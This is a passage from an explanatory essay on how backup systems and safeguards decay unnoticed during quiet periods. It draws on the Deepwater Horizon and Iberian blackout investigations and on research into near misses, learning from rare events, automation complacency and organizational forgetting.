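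The yellow pod's valve should never have gone into service. Emails suggest that workers on the rig had rebuilt it themselves. Transocean's instructions, in force since 2002, required them to power both coils at once after a rebuild and check that the valve moved, which would have exposed the crossed wires. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had done this. The valve was therefore another fallback that had never worked, at least since the rebuild. The batteries did deteriorate, although the blue pod's battery ran down because of a wiring fault. Nobody examined when or how that fault arose.

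Some people did know about the problem with the blades. The manufacturer rated them for the larger pipe when the rig went into service in 2001, but by 2007 its guidance implied that they were too weak to cut it. At least one senior supervisor on the rig knew this. Transocean had a workaround, in which a stronger ram cut the pipe and the blind shear ram then sealed the well, but the deadman could not carry out both steps. The mismatch did not matter on the night of April 20, because the preventer held the smaller 5½-inch pipe.

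In June 2003 the rig's blades had cut 6⅝-inch pipe during an emergency disconnect, which the crew triggers from the rig. That might have been reassuring, but one success excludes only failure rates above 95 percent. The disconnect also ran on power from the rig, so it did not test the deadman's batteries.

### Tests that a faulty backup can pass

After the accident, American rules required crews to test the deadman. In the industry's recommended version, the crew cuts the power and hydraulics and watches whether the ram closes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that the ram will close if any one of the four computers works, so a system with three failed computers can pass. Suppose each computer independently has a 30 percent chance of having failed. The system would pass 99 percent of the time, but in about three-quarters of those passes at least one computer would have failed.

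The board therefore wanted crews to test each computer separately. Separate tests would have found the blue pod's faults but might have missed the yellow pod's faulty valve, which opened normally when only one coil had power. To find both kinds of fault, a crew has to test the parts one at a time and then together.

Even specialists looking for faults got misleading results. During the first round of examinations ashore, the yellow pod completed the deadman sequence in all three attempts. The first attempt was slow, and the board thinks this is because the weak battery died partway through, which freed the valve to open. The examiners' test equipment also powered both coils when they tried to power one, and only one when they tried to power both.

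Regular use did not always reveal faults either. A second valve in the yellow pod had the same crossed wires, and the crew used it during ordinary drilling to control another part of the preventer. The daily drilling reports contain no record of trouble with it.

A test can also skip the part that has failed. In 2005, a process unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled, and an explosion followed. An alarm should have warned operators that liquid was too high in a drum. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The float had a defect that probably kept it from rising properly in liquid, and pushing it with a rod hid this. The manufacturer recommended testing the alarm by raising the liquid level.

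### Restarting the Iberian grid

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes in *28 April 2025 Blackout* how a runaway rise in voltage made generators in Spain disconnect one after another.

Spain and Portugal both had an automatic defense plan, which disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. It activated on 28 April 2025 but could not stop the blackout. A briefing on the official investigation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), explains that the plan was not suited to a blackout caused by excess voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Spain also had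 equipment that could absorb the excess, but operators switched it by hand and had no time to connect the roughly 42 percent still idle. The defense plan's equipment may have been working properly, but the plan no longer covered every way the grid could fail, and the investigators recommended updating it to deal with fast changes in voltage.

The remaining fallback was the ability to restart the grid, which engineers call black start. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run their pumps and controls, so they cannot start when the grid is dead. A few can start from their own batteries or small generators. Operators use these stations to energize a nearby stretch of line, then gradually connect customers and other power stations, keeping supply and demand in balance. Each area restarted this way is an electrical island, and operators eventually join the islands together. In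 2025 they could also draw power from neighboring countries whose grids were still running.

In a Spanish analysis of the blackout, Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren list the system's most serious earlier incidents, in 1977, 1987 and 1994, and note that none led to a total loss of voltage. Nobody had therefore needed to restart the whole peninsula's grid for nearly half a century, and possibly longer.

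By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, Spain had eight electrical islands running, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. But some of the first black start attempts failed, and certain lines tripped repeatedly. heise online also reports that units meant for black start sometimes failed.

These failures delayed the recovery but did not prevent it, because the operators had several places to start from and a connection to the rest of Europe. A backup with many separate systems can tolerate a failure rate that would be dangerous in a single one, provided the systems don't share a fault. Unit 1 at Fukushima had two condenser loops, but the same loss of power could close the valves on both.

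The eight islands were the successes, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts. If two of ten independent attempts had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If eight of sixteen had failed, the range would be about 25 to 75 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because all the attempts were made on the same damaged system on the same afternoon. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. A unit that starts on the second try is a nuisance to a grid operator, but the same delay in a hospital's generator could kill a patient on a ventilator.

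A black-start unit may fail because it has decayed or because somebody has changed something around it. Digital Substation, summarizing the final report, lists mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. Testing after changes is sensible because if a modification disables a unit a month after its test, a three-year schedule alone would leave it disabled for another 35 months.

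### What accident reports can show

Accident investigations show that latent failures can last through quiet periods and survive routine checks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the blowout preventer's deadman system had defects before the rig lowered the preventer onto the Macondo well, so every weekly test there missed them. One well-documented case like this is enough to refute a manager who argues that a serious fault would surely have come to light by now.

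A collection of such cases cannot show how common the problem is, because most fallbacks come to attention only when they fail. Suppose two industries have each had ten disasters in which a fallback did not work. If fallbacks fail 2 percent of the time in the first industry and 40 percent in the second, they were needed about 500 times in the first and 25 times in the second. The ten reports from each industry could still look much alike, with similar miswired valves and missing test records. Telling the industries apart would require counting the roughly 490 successes in the first and 15 in the second, but successes seldom get long reports. For example, the board's study of the failure of the Deepwater Horizon's blades gives only one short paragraph to the cut they made in 2003.

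Investigators examine failed equipment much more closely than equipment that works. They traced the circuits in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer pods wire by wire and found crossed wires. Nobody can tell from this one preventer how common the fault was on other rigs. Estimating that would require opening pods on rigs that had not had an accident.

The Iberian investigation partly avoids this bias because European rules require an expert panel after any blackout of this size, so the panel would have reviewed the restart even if every unit had started immediately. A rule like this selects cases in which a backup was needed, whether or not it worked. If investigators applied it to smaller outages as well, and published the number of attempts along with the failures, they could eventually estimate a failure rate.

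None of the three cases shows that a quiet period caused the neglect. The condenser's failsafe was part of the design. Somebody crossed the wires in the yellow pod's valve, which could have happened just as easily on a rig with frequent emergencies. The quiet years left these faults in place because no demand exposed them. At NASA, by contrast, dated documents show reviewers citing earlier flights as a reason to accept eroded O-rings. The inquiries into the condenser and the blowout preventer contain no comparable record of people dropping a test because nothing had gone wrong.

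The tests may also have been skipped for other reasons. Repeatedly closing the shear ram at high pressure might wear it out, and the rules did not require the test. A crew that had just been through a blowout might have skipped it for the same reasons. To find out whether quiet years matter, researchers could compare rigs with the same equipment and rules, some of which had recently come close to a blowout, and see which crews had tested the deadman.

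## Experiments on rare failures, near misses and unused safeguards

The inquiries into Fukushima and the Deepwater Horizon found hidden faults, but they could not show that quiet years had led anyone to neglect a backup. Experiments can test for this effect directly, though none covers every step from a quiet period to a neglected backup. Some experiments test how people judge near misses, or how much weight they give to a failure they have rarely or never seen. Others test whether people keep using a safeguard, or keep watching a machine, while nothing goes wrong.

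### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or a near miss. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those for the manager whose mission failed. The experiment tests how an organization judges an event afterwards. If reviewers count a near miss as a success, nobody has a reason to look for the weakness behind it.

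A second set of studies tested how near misses affect later decisions. Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph about an earlier near miss. That group chose the riskier option more often, apparently because its members felt less at risk, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other. If so, a manager could state the correct probability of a failure and still act as though it were smaller.

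Relaxing somewhat after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose a manager thinks the chance of failure on each risky run is equally likely to be 10 percent or 40 percent, for an average of 25 percent. By Bayes' rule, one safe run raises the probability that the chance is 10 percent to 60 percent, and the average falls to 22 percent. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating and concluded that it did not fully explain their results.

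A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios about a hurricane, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. An article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, calls the first kind a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one.

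People can often see the same near miss as either good coping or good luck. When the hospital's computers went down for forty minutes in the night, no patient needed a new drug, so the staff will probably feel they coped. If they learn that the screens came back two minutes before a patient's insulin was due, and that nobody had the dose on paper, they will probably feel they were lucky. An incident report that describes what would have happened next is therefore more useful than one that records only the absence of harm. This also applies to the close calls before the Washington collision.

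*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) also reports the near-miss effect. But Dillon and Tinsley worked on all three of these studies, so the matching results are not independent confirmation. Participants were also mostly reacting to imaginary situations, and people may dismiss a lucky escape more easily when they read about it than when they live through it.

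### Learning the odds by experience

A quiet period usually consists of many uneventful days rather than one dramatic near miss. Psychologists have used gambles for small sums of money to study how people learn from a series of events like this.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Each student faced three of the study's six problems, each a choice between two gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and odds on a screen. The others saw only two buttons, and each click showed one result drawn at random from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked for free before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at 2 cents a point.

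The table shows how many students in each group chose the option that was worth more on average.

| Choice | Worth more on average | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | The gamble | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4, or 25% chance of winning 3 | The 20% chance | 64% | 44% |
| Certain loss of 3, or 10% chance of losing 32 | The certain loss | 64% | 28% |
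| Certain loss of 3, or 80% chance of losing 4 | The certain loss | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | The gamble | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | The 2.5% chance | 64% | 12% |

The choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32 most resembles deciding whether to maintain a fallback. The certain loss is like the yearly cost of maintenance, and the rare loss is like needing the fallback and not having it. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2 points against 3. Most students who read the odds chose the certain loss, while most who sampled took the gamble. In every row, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare event less weight than those who read the odds. The difference was statistically significant in all but the second row.

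One reason is that the students looked at very few results, with a median of 15 clicks across both buttons. As a result, 78 percent of them saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. In the choice with the possible loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Most small samples are misleading in this way, even though the draws are fair. The chance that ten draws will miss a 5 percent event altogether is

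0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If an event has a 5 percent chance of occurring on each draw, about 60 percent of people who make ten draws will never see it. Another 32 percent will see it once, which suggests a rate of 10 percent, and 9 percent will see it at least twice. The observed rate averaged over everyone is still 5 percent. If each draw is a year, six in ten organizations with a 5 percent yearly risk of a serious failure will have a decade without one. The other four will have at least one failure and may spend too much on protection. It takes 59 draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once.

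People can also change their minds very quickly. In one game, they choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tend to accept the certain loss, but in fewer than five rounds they prefer the gamble. Four rounds of this gamble pass without a loss 81 percent of the time, so such a run gives very little information about the risk.

### Poor samples or poor judgment

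Researchers disagree about whether the students who sampled made an error in judgment. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) report that Fox and Hadar attributed the difference to sampling error, arguing that people give a rare event a sensible weight for the number of times they have seen it, but most have seen it too seldom. The rival view is that people give rare events too little weight even after seeing them at their true rate. Barron and Ursino found that the effect persisted when people saw every outcome.

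The disagreement affects which remedy an organization should choose. If the samples are the whole problem, an organization can largely solve it by giving its managers records from many similar sites. If people also discount rare failures they know about, better records will help less, and the organization may need a rule that does not leave the decision to managers.

A large review supports a mixture of the two. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 choices after sampling. Readers' and samplers' choices differed by about 10 or 13 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky. When both were risky, it nearly disappeared on one measure and shrank on the other.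 Keeping a fallback usually means accepting a known loss to avoid a risk, so it is closer to the choice between a safe option and a risky one.

Small samples were the main cause of the gap. In 36 percent of the trials, people stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. But when Wulff and colleagues looked only at people whose samples came close to the true odds, a gap remained in five of the six gambles with enough data to check. Across experiments that tried to reduce or remove sampling error, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1.

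Another suggested cause is that people give more weight to what they saw last, which would explain why an old disaster influences them less. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of each student's draws predicted 75 percent of the final choices, and the first half only 59 percent. But of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues counted, ten found such an effect, nine did not, and two found that people gave more weight to early results.

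Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, accept that a gap exists but regard its causes and exact nature as unclear. The gap can also be small. An experiment accompanying *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* reused some of the Haifa gambles, and 48 percent of the readers' choices and 43 percent of the samplers' were consistent with giving rare events too much weight.

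These experiments can help explain why staff come to think they will never need a fallback, but not why they would think it works, since an idle fallback produces no results for them to sample.

### Paying for a safeguard and using it

People who choose to protect themselves may later stop doing so. Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006), in *The Effect of Experience on Using a Safety Device*, studied car radios in Israel. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars paid more for a radio with a detachable front panel, which they could take with them to deter thieves. After only two weeks, most had stopped detaching it.

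The buyers had thought theft likely enough to justify paying extra, and two weeks could not have taught them much about that risk. If an unprotected radio had a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of no theft in two weeks would be 99.8 percent. The buyers did learn that removing the panel every time they parked was a nuisance. Their behavior fits the gambling results, since a rare theft had little influence on people who had never suffered one. It also fits a simpler explanation, that they had underestimated the effort. Drivers who do not wear a seat belt are in a similar position, because each safe trip makes fastening it look like wasted effort.

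A detachable panel is a safeguard rather than a fallback, and using it takes effort every day. Paper charts kept in a cupboard as a fallback need almost no effort, so people have less reason to tire of them. The drill that keeps the charts usable is more like the panel, because it takes time and nearly always seems unnecessary afterwards.

In a laboratory experiment, Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues had people run a simulated computer system for 20 periods of ten trials each (*The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, 2020). Participants could buy an update that removed the risk of a "security failure", which cost 100 points. In one version the update always cost 10 points, so it was worth buying if it prevented a failure more than one time in ten.

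Some participants also knew that the system would sometimes update itself. Aharonov-Majar and colleagues found that knowing this made them update less by hand, but that the effect disappeared with experience. The initial effect resembles what happened at NASA, where managers relied on a second O-ring that nobody had shown to work. It is less clear why the effect disappeared. Participants may have learned not to rely on the automatic updates, or their own results may have come to influence them more than anything they had read at the start.

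Reminding people of a risk with statistics can backfire. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016) reports that people can take more risk when they are told how often a rare hazard occurs. A hospital that posts a monthly count of serious outages, which is nearly always zero, might likewise make its staff less careful.

The other is to penalize people who take risks. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, ran two preregistered experiments, publishing their plans beforehand. In the first, participants chose repeatedly between three options, and the safe one paid best on average. The researchers taxed the more attractive of the two risky options. A moderate tax made people's choices safer, but a heavy one made them less safe. In the second experiment, a high tax again did harm. One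 possible reason is that penalizing one shortcut makes another look better. For example, if a hospital disciplines nurses for skipping the evening medication list, they might print it on time but never read it.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

When a machine does a job and a person watches for its mistakes, the person is the backup. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch themselves.

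The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. When participants had no steering or fuel to manage, they caught the failures very efficiently under either arrangement.

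In this experiment, people apparently became less attentive because the routine behaved predictably, even when its reliability was constantly low and they met plenty of failures. Later writers often cite the experiment for a slightly different conclusion, that reliable machines make people inattentive. A failure-free period is one kind of predictable run, but this experiment did not include one.

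In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automatic system fail only once. One group steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple watching task. In the group with all three jobs, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten. That group was also worse at noticing the failure than people who watched for engine malfunctions under manual control.

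Ordinary fatigue may account for part of this, since the group with the simple watching task also got worse over the half hour. People who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late, which suggests that competing work matters a good deal. The comparison with manual control is better evidence that relying on automation has its own effect, because that comparison does not depend on when in the session the failure came.

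A person on standby for a machine may stay alert if they sometimes have to do the job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested two ways of moving a task between machine and person during a session. One used a model of when people need the task back, and the other used the person's performance. Both improved monitoring. Like a hospital drill, taking the task back gives people practice and reminds them that they may have to do the job.

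Training can include failures too. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Before accepting a diagnosis, participants could look up the readings needed to verify it. Those who had met failures of the aid in training checked more of these readings than those who had not, but still not all of them. The participants who later followed false advice tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment supports showing operators real failures as well as warning them, but it was small and did not show how long the benefit lasts.

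### The dispute over complacency

Researchers usually call this decline in attention complacency. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized the term in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that it is an everyday label used as if it were an explanation. When an operator misses a failure, an analyst says the operator was complacent, but the only evidence for this is the missed failure. The label restates the outcome without breaking it down into anything measurable, so no observation can prove it wrong.

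Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They mainly defended the three concepts in their title, which Dekker and his co-authors had criticized on similar grounds. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from performance, through behavior, bodily signals and questionnaires, and use them to predict performance. Trust in automation is the closest of the three to complacency.

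Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of relabeling partly applies to the 1993 flight experiment, which inferred complacency from the failures people missed. But the experimenters also changed a condition in advance and showed that misses depended on it, which relabeling alone could not do. Bahner and colleagues avoid more of the problem by counting the readings people looked up, so they could call someone's checking inadequate even if the aid had always given good advice.

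An operator can miss most faults without being complacent, if there is no better way to divide their attention. Suppose a fault shows on a screen for ten seconds, and an operator who is also steering can spare a glance only every 40 seconds. That operator will miss about three faults in four.

The right amount of checking is easier to set for idle equipment, because a formula gives the cheapest test interval. If that interval is one year and a hospital tests every five, the hospital is testing too rarely, even if an outage never comes. An investigator who can show this has found something more useful than that the staff "became complacent," which on its own probably just redescribes the accident.

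### From single people to organizations

The longest of these laboratory studies run for a few sessions. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), for example, tested whether people noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. Nobody in such a study leaves, forgets a skill or buys new equipment, so experimenters can detect a change in attention but miss most of the ways a fallback decays over years.

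Household surveys cover longer periods. Carrier Management (2024) reports on research that used five surveys of 2,774 people in Texas and Florida between 2017 and 2022. As time passed after a hurricane, people thought another was less likely to injure them or damage their homes. Their most common preparations were cheap, such as putting together an emergency kit or reading about what to do. The findings suggest that the sense of risk also fades outside the laboratory, but they don't show that people let their preparations lapse as a result. Households also differ from organizations in having no maintenance department, which can keep working after concern fades.

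The stakes in the Haifa experiment were also lower than in many organizations, since the most anyone could win or lose on one draw was 64 cents. In a later experiment that Wulff and colleagues review, people who stood to earn ten times as much looked at 33 results instead of 11, yet the gap between readers and samplers was still 13 points. An organization with lives at stake might look at even more. But unlike the students' draws, which were free, every proof test of a fallback costs money and may interrupt the work the fallback is meant to protect.

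Staff turnover may even reverse the effect. A nurse who has learned about outages from six quiet years of work probably gives them too little weight. A new nurse who reads a vivid account of the last long outage may give them more weight, as people in the gambling experiments did when rare events were described to them. Without that account, the new nurse has neither a memory of an outage nor a warning about one. Experiments that test one person at a time cannot show which case is more common.

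How an organization makes decisions may matter more than any of this. In the Haifa experiment, 72 percent of the students who learned by sampling outcomes took the gamble that might lose 32 points, compared with 36 percent of those who read the odds. Suppose that five managers vote on whether to drop a fallback, and that each is as likely to favor dropping it as the students were to gamble. If the majority decides, managers who have learned by experience will drop it 86 percent of the time and those who have read the odds 25 percent, so the gap between them grows from 36 percentage points to 61. If any one manager can veto the change, the figures fall to 19 percent and less than 1 percent. These figures hold only if the managers judge independently. Five people who have sat through the same quiet years probably do not, and a veto gives less protection the more alike they think.

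## How organizations learn and forget between accidents

Unlike a person, an organization can write a lesson into a procedure, budget for it and teach it to people who joined after the accident. But staff leave, procedures change and budgets shrink, so it is not obvious whether organizations would handle rare failures better or worse than the people in the gambling experiments did.

### Learning from one event or none

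Serious accidents are so rare that an organization may have had only one, or none. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, asked how organizations can learn from so little experience. They looked at two strategies: learning more from the events that did happen, and simulating experience.

Suppose a hospital's computers go down for forty minutes at three in the morning, and its log records one outage without harm. Managers could learn more from the outage by asking everyone involved what they saw. A nurse might say that the cupboard with the paper forms was locked, a pharmacist that she couldn't look up allergies, and a technician that the spare server had started with last week's data. The managers would then have three faults to fix.

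They could also work out what would have happened at another time of day. Suppose somebody on the ward needs a new drug about once every four hours at night and three times an hour by day. A forty-minute outage would then have an 85 percent chance of passing without a new order at night, but an 86 percent chance of sending a nurse to the paper forms at midday. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how much luck was involved. The estimate is only as good as the assumed figures, though, and managers who want reassurance can choose figures that make the risk look small.

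March and colleagues also point to a conflict between agreeing on what an event meant and interpreting it correctly. People have to agree before they can act together, but NASA's reviewers agreed about the O-ring damage on the space shuttle and were wrong. Asking more people for their interpretations makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake, but it also makes agreement harder.

The later paper *Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) helps explain why an event can matter much more to one person than to another. It distinguishes two views of rare events. The first treats a rare event as a probability, which people usually estimate from how often the event has happened. The second treats it as an opportunity to make sense of something unusual by concentrating on the features that stand out.

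The two views can lead to very different conclusions about the same outage. If a hospital starts with a hundred years of records from similar hospitals, containing ten long outages, one more outage in the next year raises its estimated rate only from 0.1 to about 0.109 a year. But if the nurses discover during that outage that the medication form has no space for the new pumps' settings, one outage is enough to show that the fallback would have failed every time. On this reasoning, organizations should learn more from failures than from successes, because a success gives them little to investigate.

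### What launch records suggest

The best-known test of that idea uses rocket launches, which either reach orbit or fail. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, separated each launch organization's past successes from its past failures and examined how each affected later launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data cover more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, about 9 percent. Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of an outcome. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than organizations with none on record.

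Their model also let old experience count for less than new experience. If an organization keeps a fraction d of what it learned each year, the effect of one event after t years is

original effect × d^t

The estimate of d, the share of learning retained from one year to the next, was 0.89 for failures and 0.34 for successes. If those rates stay constant, an organization loses half of what it learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what it learned from a success in less than eight months. Challenger and Columbia were lost seventeen years apart, and about 14 percent of a lesson from a failure would survive that long.

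The figure for success needs some care, because it is hard to measure how fast an effect fades if there was hardly any effect to begin with. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), a University of Colorado Denver press release, the researchers say they found little significant learning from success, though they do not rule it out in other settings. If one success cut the odds of failure by 1 percent, it would be hard to tell whether the cut a year later was 0.34 percent or 0.89 percent from data with only 426 failures.

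The article in strategy+business also suggests that successful organizations may become complacent and more prone to mishaps, but the figures don't support a claim that strong. An organization that learns little from its successes stays about as safe as it was, or drifts back to where it started, whereas a complacent one becomes less safe because it succeeded. The retention rates alone can't distinguish between the two.

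Desai explains the difference by arguing that a failure sends people looking for solutions. He contrasts NASA's mild response to the foam loss of October 2002 with the 29 recommendations that followed the loss of Columbia. If he is right, much of the benefit comes from the money, time and authority that an investigation brings, and an organization could get some of that benefit by investigating before anything goes wrong.

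Organizations also forget what they learn from failures. In May 1986 a Delta rocket carrying a weather satellite broke up after its main engine shut down 71 seconds into the flight. A wire had chafed against the rocket's structure. According to The Space Review's *All things old are new again*, new procedures followed, but the fault recurred 12 years later. At the rate of forgetting Madsen and Desai estimated, about a quarter of the lesson would have remained by then. A single recurrence cannot confirm that rate, and the new procedures may simply never have reached the people who needed them.

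Organizations could in principle learn from near misses between failures, since near misses are far more common. Madsen has said that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights. But Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) covers a study by Madsen and others in which airlines learned mainly from the kinds of near miss that people already knew could cause accidents. One of its examples is Southwest Flight 1455, which in March 2000 ran through a metal blast fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, and stopped near a gas station. The researchers cite the pilots' steep, fast approach, known as a "slam dunk", as an example of normalization of deviance.

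A hospital that has never had a long outage has no past accident to prompt it to take small problems with its backup paper charts seriously, so it is least likely to learn from those problems.

### Drug firms between safety and innovation

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) asked why organizations that change after an accident often change back. They developed a theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, then tested it on every pharmaceutical firm that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

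One theory holds that a serious error pushes a firm towards safety and away from competing aims, such as efficiency and innovation. Over time this effect weakens, the other aims regain attention, and the activities that come with them lead to the next error. Liu and Triantis (2024), in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, describe the trade-off for a drug firm. A firm focused on safety tries to avoid developing a drug that turns out to be harmful, while a firm focused on other goals worries more about failing to produce a drug that would have been safe. Working harder to avoid one of these mistakes makes the other more likely.

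The results supported the theory. They also resemble James Reason's account of organizations that spend on protection after an accident and on production as the years pass. The study improves on accident investigations because the researchers tested the theory on different cases from the ones they used to form it, and because they selected firms that had introduced drugs, whether or not something had gone wrong.

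It is less clear that protection eroded, because the theory concerns the balance between aims, which can shift back without any cuts. Suppose a firm spends $30 million on safety and $70 million on innovation. After a harmful drug, it moves to $50 million on each. Later it grows and raises innovation spending to $117 million, while safety stays at $50 million. Safety's share is back to about 30 percent, but the firm still spends the extra $20 million a year on safety that it added after the error.

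Eight years is also a short time to watch organizations learn, forget and learn again. NASA's two accidents were more than twice that far apart. A serious error can cost a firm money through lost sales and lawsuits, so a temporary drop in new products might reflect a shortage of cash as much as a new concern for safety.

### Floods as a natural experiment

Organizations partly cause their own failures, so it is hard to separate the effects of a failure from those of everything else about the organization. The effects of a flood are easier to isolate because households do not cause the floods that hit them. The economist Justin Gallagher used this in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) to study flood insurance across the United States, comparing how many people held policies in communities that had just flooded with the numbers elsewhere and in other years.

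In Gallagher's data, the number of flood insurance policies rose by about 9 percent in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to its old level. In communities that had not flooded but received the same local television, the rise was about a third as large. The household surveys after hurricanes had shown only that people's sense of risk fades, while these data show that people also drop their insurance.

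Some decline in insurance is reasonable, because each dry year is evidence that floods are rare. But a household with a perfect memory would lower its estimate of the risk slowly. If it knew of one flood in the previous 50 years, it would estimate the yearly risk at 1/50, or 2 percent. A new flood would raise this to 2/51, or nearly 4 percent, and the estimate would take another 49 dry years to return to 2 percent. Insurance fell back much faster. Gallagher concluded that the pattern fits people who revise their estimates sensibly but forget past floods or never knew about them.

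Organizations can also become less careful after a failure, either because the people who remember it are replaced or because they stop worrying about it. A family that moves to a town five years after a flood may not know it happened, so insurance in the town can lapse even if nobody has forgotten the flood. Staff turnover can similarly leave a hospital with few people who remember its last long outage. Telling new people about old failures would help in that case, but it would do less for people who remember the event and have stopped worrying about it.

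Insurance resembles a fallback in that people pay for it every year and rarely need it, so Gallagher's study is good evidence about people dropping protection after quiet years. But a policy doesn't deteriorate, and a household can see whether it has one, so the study provides no evidence about protection that decays while people still believe they have it.

### Forgetting as a loss nobody chose

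Researchers use "forgetting" loosely for most of these declines. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, defines it more narrowly as an organization's unintentional loss of knowledge or practices. The loss can be sudden, as in a restructuring, or gradual, as people stop understanding where a lesson came from and what it was for. He uses "organizational amnesia" only for an organization that repeatedly loses critical lessons because it has no way to retain them.

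Broekema argues that organizational learning is cyclical: organizations gain and lose lessons all the time, and improve only while they gain more than they lose. Much other research treats learning as cumulative, with each crisis adding to what an organization knows. Broekema thinks the losses matter most when people have to keep a lesson for a long time without using it. A hospital with an unused paper procedure is in this position. His article is conceptual and does not measure how fast such lessons disappear. He also accepts that forgetting can be useful, since some lessons go out of date.

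By his definition, a manager who cancels a drill to save money has not forgotten anything, and much of what people call forgetting may be cost-cutting of this kind. *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016), an opinion piece from the University of Texas at Austin, puts "gradual forgetting" at the root of the Columbia accident but explains it by the growing importance of deadlines. "Forgetting" is the wrong word if managers knew what they were giving up to meet those deadlines.

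### A simulation of the cycle

Liu and Triantis turned the theory of learning and forgetting into equations and ran them on a computer. Their model has two quantities that build up and drain away: attention to serious errors, A, and safety knowledge, K. Leaving out a scaling constant, attention changes each month by

E(A* − A)/Tg − A/Te

Here E is 1 if a serious error has just occurred and 0 if not, A* is the level of attention the organization wants, and Tg and Te set how quickly attention grows and fades. An error makes attention jump towards A*. Without errors, only the last term remains, and attention fades.

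Knowledge follows attention with a delay. The model converts attention into a number S between 0 and 1, which stands for the organization's focus on safety. If S is above K, people gain knowledge, and if it is below K, they lose it. More knowledge then lowers the chance of an error:

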